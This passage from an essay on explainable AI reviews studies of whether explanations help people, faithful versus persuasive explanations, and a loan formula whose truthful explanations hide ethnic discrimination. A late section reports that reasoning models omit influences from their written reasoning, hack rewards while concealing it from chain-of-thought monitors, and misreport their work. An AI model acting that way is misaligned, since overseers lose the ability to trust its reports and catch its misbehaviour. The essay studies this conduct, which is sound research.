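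In a small experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Ordinary explanations can still greatly improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5%. Those who saw explanations by human experts got only 55.5%, and showing the model's probabilities did not help. People given the language model's explanations also corrected 47.5%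 of the model's errors, the highest rate of any group.

Judging by the percentages, the groups were probably small, perhaps 20 people each, but the difference is large. It also counts against the view that an explanation needs a foil to be useful. The explanations may have helped people catch errors here because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check an argument against the text.

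People who can check the facts behind an explanation do not always use the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI fact-checker that explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty, or only expressed its uncertainty in numbers. Everyone could also open the documents the AI had used. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to go to the documents.

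### Miller's case against explaining recommendations

By 2023, Miller had come to doubt that explaining an AI's recommendation was a good way to help people decide. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what you should do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, but when Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

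Miller cites experiments in which people accepted wrong recommendations even with explanations, and others in which people ignored good recommendations. Many participants paid little attention to the explanations. In a study by Miller and others, many expert board gamers did not really engage with an AI assistant's recommendations, and adding explanations did not help. Other researchers had found that people may believe they understand a system better even when its explanations contain no useful information.

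He argues that these failures happen because a recommendation takes control away from the person who has to decide and does not fit how people reach decisions. A doctor who sees a symptom thinks of diseases that could have caused it, then looks for evidence to tell them apart. If a program gives a diagnosis with an explanation, the doctor has to work out why the program produced that diagnosis as well as what is wrong with the patient.

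A contrastive explanation does not solve this problem. A doctor can ask why the program diagnosed melanoma rather than another skin cancer, but the answer will give only the reasons for choosing melanoma. Miller calls such explanations "persuasive" because they leave out any evidence for the alternative.

Miller proposes that the program present evidence and leave the judgement to the user, an approach he calls evaluative AI. In his example, a program that can recognise seven kinds of skin lesion first narrows them down to three. The doctor chooses to examine basal cell carcinoma first. The program shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way.

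Miller supports this with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Those who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

He admits that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more effort. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when the user has time to think. The approach may also be less popular than his audience suggested. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants working through time-critical medical cases rated AI support more effective than no support, whether or not it included a recommendation. Significantly more of them preferred the version with recommendations to having no AI.

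### Tests of giving evidence for and against

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The program measured how strongly each feature supported each price with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

$$\text{weight}=\log\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{this price})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{either other price})}$$

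The top of the fraction is how common the feature is among houses at the price in question, and the bottom is how common it is among houses at the other two prices. Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are in one district, but only 20% of other houses are. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm is positive, so being in that district supports a low price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be negative and count against a low price.

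The 302 participants were in three groups. One saw the program's answer and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without learning which price it concerned. The third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the program was right about half of them.

| | Answer with its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
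|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident when they are wrong or unsure when they are right. The people who saw evidence for every price had the best scores, though the improvement was small, and they took no longer than the others. They were much less likely than the people with recommendations to repeat the program's mistakes, and slightly more likely to reject a correct answer.

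Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the program is right. A person responds correctly by agreeing with its right answers and disagreeing with its wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate program, the two designs would produce the same share of correct responses when the program was right about 76% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people shown recommendations would respond correctly about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for people shown only the evidence. The result therefore supports withholding an unreliable program's recommendations, and perhaps showing those of a very reliable one.

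In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to give reasons for their choices. People who saw evidence for every price used it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had about equally good support. But for one expensive house, the evidence strongly supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it wrongly chose medium. People who saw evidence without a price attached tended to ignore it and rely on what they already knew about houses, because they did not know what the evidence was meant to support.

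Other work suggests the benefits may not appear in every task. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested 290 people on judging whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no AI, some received recommendations with or without further help, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The approaches differed in how readily people said a theme was present (their bias), but not in how well people performed.

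Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested arguments for and against a language model's answers. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most could follow but not solve. Each person judged whether the model's answers to eight problems were right, and four were.

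| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60.4% |

(The rejection rates follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, since half the answers were wrong.)

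Reading the argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. People who read the arguments for and against it rejected the most wrong answers. Palod and colleagues say that only this condition really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements. The largest improvement over seeing no explanation was about 13 judgements in 200, which could be chance.

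Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanations contrastive, but these explanations give arguments for and against one answer rather than comparing it with a particular foil. They are closer to Miller's later proposal, except that the user still sees the model's answer first. Unlike readers of an LSAT question, people in this experiment could not check the arguments for themselves, which may be why the one-sided explanations did so much less to help them catch errors.

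### How far Miller changed his mind

Miller says his earlier account of explanation still applies to evaluative AI. The evidence should still be causal and selected, and users should still be able to compare options and ask for more. The main change is that the explanation is now about what the user has to decide on, such as a patient's symptoms, rather than the program's output, as it was in his survey.

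This extends the earlier argument in one respect. If the user picks the hypotheses to examine, the program no longer has to guess the foil, which is the alternative the user is thinking of. The weight of evidence is also contrastive, since it compares each price with the others.

People who saw evidence for all three house prices had 18 weights to look at instead of six, but they made better judgements in about the same time. This result fits less well with the advice to give only a few causes. It does not refute Miller's claim that irrelevant causes get in the way, because the extra evidence was relevant to their decision. But someone choosing between options may need to see much more than the differences that favour the program's answer.

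Miller has revised his practical advice. He had hoped that better explanations of outputs would help people know when to trust a program, but he now thinks that for many important decisions the program should not start by giving an output. This change does not affect someone whom a lender has already refused, who has no decision to make about the loan but still wants to know why the program rejected the application.

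## Whether an explanation can suit its audience and stay true to the system

A person refused a loan can rarely check the lender's explanation against the program that made the decision. This worries researchers who think an explanation should above all be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output. Explanations shaped to what people readily accept may persuade them without informing them.

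### Miller on truth and persuasion

Parts of Miller's survey seem to allow explanations that put persuasion ahead of truth. Miller observes that people sometimes explain in order to persuade, and that the explainer and the explainee may want different things. If a program explains itself to win trust, he writes, convincing people that its decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause. He thinks the program might then do well to offer an explanation that is less likely to be true but that the explainee finds more convincing. He later suggests that such a program could give simplicity, generality and coherence with people's beliefs as much weight as likelihood, or even more.

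People accept simple explanations too readily. In an experiment that Miller describes, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the single explanation that she is pregnant to the combined explanation that she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis and has a stomach virus. Tania Lombrozo pointed out that they may have thought one cause was more likely than three together. In a similar experiment, she gave people figures that made the combination more likely, and their preference for the simple explanation weakened but did not disappear. An explainer who only wanted people to accept the explanation would therefore sometimes give them the wrong diagnosis.

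Miller calls truth a necessary but not sufficient condition for an explanation. This is compatible with choosing a less likely explanation when the explainer is unsure of the causes. A doctor can offer the less likely of two diagnoses without saying anything known to be false. But Miller supposes that a program can identify the causes of its own decisions with certainty. Each candidate cause then either contributed to the output or did not, so a "less likely" explanation could only be false.

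Miller removes the contradiction in a footnote, where he writes that facts meet the truth condition if they are "either true or considered likely by the explainee". But a false explanation could then qualify just by being believable. His formal definition has the same problem, because conditions CE1 to CE4 cover only the contexts that the explainee thinks possible, which may not include the real one.

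Miller's remarks permitting less likely explanations are brief, and he could withdraw them without changing the rest of his argument. Grice's maxims, which he recommends to explainers, forbid saying what one believes to be false, and by 2023 he was using "persuasive" as a criticism. The objection that an explainer can mislead while citing only true causes is harder to answer.

### Explanations fitted to human bias

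Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations of a model. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format, such as a ten-level decision tree, allows. A persuasive explanation matches the model less closely in order to suit users' preferences, knowledge or abilities.

Herman's main concern is how researchers test explanations. People better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation method can score well in a user study by producing explanations that fit their mistakes. Researchers then publish the methods that score best, and others copy them. The field could drift towards explanations that confirm what people already believe, without anyone deciding to give up accuracy.

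Herman reports no experiment, and a later paper's reference list marks Herman's paper as withdrawn. Still, the worry applies to a view that researchers hold. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) credits Herman with identifying the trade-off between faithful and easily understood explanations, and also reports a consensus that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. But if a program has relied on something absurd, a good explanation of its output should not overlap with anyone's intuitions.

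Miller himself praises a system that chooses what to cite according to a known human bias. The system judges whether two pictures show the same person. If it judges that they do, its explanation cites features such as clothing or a backpack; if not, it cites features such as age or hair colour. The designers wanted to make the explanations more acceptable, but had not yet evaluated them when Miller wrote. The rule selects features according to the system's answer, rather than how much each feature mattered to that answer.

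However, Herman's category of persuasive explanations is too broad. Herman counts every loss of detail as a step towards persuasion, but only some of these losses make an explanation false. Cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 changes some of its predictions, so the shorter tree misdescribes the model. If an entomologist is told that the bee has four wings while a fly has two, the explanation is incomplete but accurate.

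### Using models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) takes the case for faithfulness further, arguing that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are interpretable in the first place instead of building explanations for opaque ones. Rudin thinks that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

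An explanation of an opaque model is often a simpler model that stands in for it. If the simpler model always gave the same outputs for the same reasons, nobody would need the original. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong about the original, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

But Rudin's proposal does not remove the need to select what goes into an explanation. Miller's arthropod classifier is just a table, and an entomologist still has to find the two features that separate a bee from a fly. A lender's formula with three terms is easy to read, yet the main reason for a refusal changes with the applicant chosen for comparison. The proposal is still valuable because it lets people check a selected explanation against the whole model, but it is unavailable for many tasks. For example, nobody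 has an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does.

### Faithful explanations that people misread

An explanation can be faithful by the usual technical standard and still give people a false idea of how a program works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show this with programs that classify a text and highlight the words behind the decision. In these programs, a selector picks out some words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had called the highlights faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

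However, the selector could pass on the answer in a code. It might highlight words near the start of a review when the review is positive and near the end when it is negative. A reader would assume that the meaning of the highlighted words mattered.

To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict the programs' decisions from the pattern of highlighting alone, without the words. For film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 54% of the time with one program and 69% with the other. For news stories in four categories, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictors used the pattern, only that they could have.

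In a second example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The program wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran". Replacing it with "Hawaii" would change the output to positive. But developers have trained the selector to imitate the highlights that people choose, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the selector highlights only "disappointed". This highlight is faithful in the technical sense, because the predictor did classify the review from that word, but it makes a prejudice look like an innocent mistake.

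Jacovi and Goldberg trace such failures to the tendency Heider and Simmel observed when people described moving triangles as having intentions. People who see a highlight imagine a person behind it. They may think this person summarised the text before deciding, or decided first and then picked out supporting evidence. These programs may have done neither. An explanation therefore has to be faithful and also match the process people read into it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that this second requirement applies only to interpretations, because evidence has no meaning until somebody interprets it.

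Jacovi and Goldberg reject simply making highlights more convincing. They argue that the person asking wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right. They regard pursuing convincing explanations as an ethical issue, especially when the model is wrong.

Their own remedy reorders the steps so that the predictor classifies the whole text first. The selector then picks words, and the program checks that the predictor gives the same output for those words alone. The new order stops the selector from influencing the decision, and the check guarantees that the selected words support the output.

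The check does not guarantee that the highlighted words were the main reason for the classification. Suppose the predictor classifies the whole film review as negative because of "Iran", but would also classify the single word "disappointed" as negative. Then highlighting "disappointed" passes the check, and the reader does not learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their highlights do not cover everything the predictor considered, but a reader may not realise how much this allows a program to leave out.

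### A refusal explained by income

The same thing can happen when the explainer knows every cause and cites only real ones. Suppose a lender uses the formula

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{income}+\text{years employed}-4\times\text{group}$$

where "group" is 1 for members of an ethnic group and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves anyone with at least 8 points. An applicant from the group has an income of 3 and four years of employment, scores 6, and gets a refusal.

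The lender correctly explains that the applicant's income was too low. With an income of 4, the applicant would have scored 8 and got the loan, so income is an actual cause of the refusal, and the explanation gives useful advice. But the applicant would also have got the loan, with 10 points, if the formula had ignored ethnicity.

A contrast does not prevent the omission, because the lender can choose the comparison.

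| | Applicant | Approved, same group | Approved, outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Years employed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Income's contribution to the gap | | −4 | 0 |
| Group's contribution to the gap | | 0 | −4 |

Both comparisons are correct. In the first, income accounts for the whole gap and ethnicity for none of it, because both people belong to the same ethnic group. The second reverses this. A lender who compared applicants only with others from their own ethnic group could truthfully explain every refusal without mentioning ethnicity.

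Several criteria for selecting causes would also favour income. People expect lenders to consider it, so it fits their beliefs, and they have some control over it. These criteria can hide the discrimination even if nobody intends to deceive the applicant.

The applicant will probably conclude that income was the reason and that there is nothing to complain about. Kirfel and colleagues found that listeners draw conclusions from which cause a speaker cites, and Grice described how speakers can imply things they do not say. Miller gives the example of a guest who is asked about the food and replies that it was certainly healthy. He also warns designers to consider what people might wrongly infer from an explanation.

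People may be more likely to accept an explanation's false implications when the explainer seems impartial. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which participants heard about a car accident from either a bystander or the driver. The speaker took some false details for granted. Participants later recalled these details as facts if they came from the bystander, but not if they came from the driver. If people see a program as neutral, they may be less careful about what its explanations imply.

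### What language models write before they answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles the explanations Miller wants because it is in ordinary prose, it mentions a few considerations out of very many, and users can ask about it. However, the lender cited a cause that somebody had checked, while usually nobody has checked the considerations in a chain of thought. The text helps produce the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it, but other influences can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

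Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of how often this happens. Researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In another test, they trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

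Both are early reasoning models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The method also measures only whether the text mentions an influence that the researchers planted, not how much of the rest of the text is accurate.

Written reasoning is still useful for catching some kinds of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded. They had GPT-4o read the written reasoning of agents doing programming tasks. This could catch far more reward hacking than monitoring only the agents' actions and outputs, and it worked even though GPT-4o was weaker than the model it monitored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same point about misbehaviour more generally.

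The other half of Baker and colleagues' title refers to what happens when developers train a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. With too much of this training, the models went on exploiting flaws but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Google later found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The detailed figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main ones:

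| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% (relative) |
| Frequency of words related to hacking | Down 61% (relative) |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the signs of hacking in its solutions rose in proportion to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty could not act on the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

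Herman feared that user studies would reward explanations that matched people's expectations. In Google's run, training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, and the reasoning became less informative.

An omission need not come from a plan to deceive. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines cases where models misreport their work. Often the written reasoning contains no plan to misreport, only a remark that it is time to summarise the work. The researchers could not tell how much of this reflected deceptive intent and how much a habit that happened to produce false reports, but the reader is misinformed either way.

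### Safeguards and what they cost

The most basic safeguard is to cite only causes that somebody has verified. For the film review, this means replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" and running the program again. In Herman's version, researchers first build the most faithful description they can and test it against the model, without asking users for their opinions. They shorten it or adapt it to an audience only afterward.

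Developers could treat written reasoning in the same way, by leaving it alone during training and producing a separate summary for users. Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. However, the reasoning may then contain things a company would rather not show anyone, and it can still be incomplete, as Anthropic's results show.

Verifying causes takes little work for a lender's formula but a lot for a large neural network, where researchers can test only some of the possible causes. An explainer who cited only verified causes would often have very little to say. Verification also would not have helped the refused applicant, because income really was a cause.

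Letting the explainee choose the foil or the comparison would have helped more. An applicant who asked, "Why did you refuse me but approve someone outside my group with the same income?" would learn about the group term. Jacovi and Goldberg built such a procedure for text. The user picks the label they expected and highlights the words they think support it. If the program would give that label for those words alone, the procedure looks for the smallest addition that changes the label back to the actual output.

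They also automated the procedure. In one example, a model had classified a business story about Siemens phones as science and technology. It would have classified the story correctly without the headline. Any one of three words or word parts in the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" and "Users") was enough to cause the error, so a developer would know where to look for the fault.

Choosing a foil takes effort, and it works best for people who already suspect the right factor. The applicant has to think of ethnicity before asking about it, and may not know anyone suitable to compare with. The lender could supply comparisons from its records, but it would have to protect other customers' privacy. A program could also answer for every possible foil, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, but then the user would again have to read a long list.

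A third safeguard is to give a short explanation and keep the full attribution available. Few applicants would read it, but a regulator or a journalist could, and one careful reader can uncover a problem that affects thousands of people. The lender would lose some secrecy, and applicants might find it easier to game the formula. The full attribution also needs to include its baseline, or preferably several, because an attribution computed only against people of the applicant's own ethnicity would give ethnicity a score of zero.

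Researchers could test directly whether an explanation misleads people, which none of these safeguards does. They could give some people the short explanation and others the same explanation with an omitted cause added, then ask both groups what they conclude. For the refused applicant, they could ask whether the lender treated the applicant fairly and what the applicant should do next. If adding the group term changes the answers, the short explanation left out something that mattered. The explainer can safely omit the exact number of years employed if adding it doesn't change the answers.

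This test is the most relevant of the four and probably the most expensive. It needs participants and someone to decide beforehand which conclusions matter. Different audiences may need different tests, since a fact that makes no difference to an applicant may matter a great deal to a regulator. Extra information can also confuse people, so a changed answer is not always an improvement. Lenders with something to hide have little reason to run the test, so a regulator might have to require it.

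An easier substitute is a fixed list of causes that an explanation must mention if they affected the output, whatever the foil and however little they contributed. For loans, the list would include protected traits such as ethnicity. The list would make some explanations longer than their readers want, and it would miss any cause nobody had thought to include. It could also miss postcodes that stand in for ethnicity, unless someone had checked for them.
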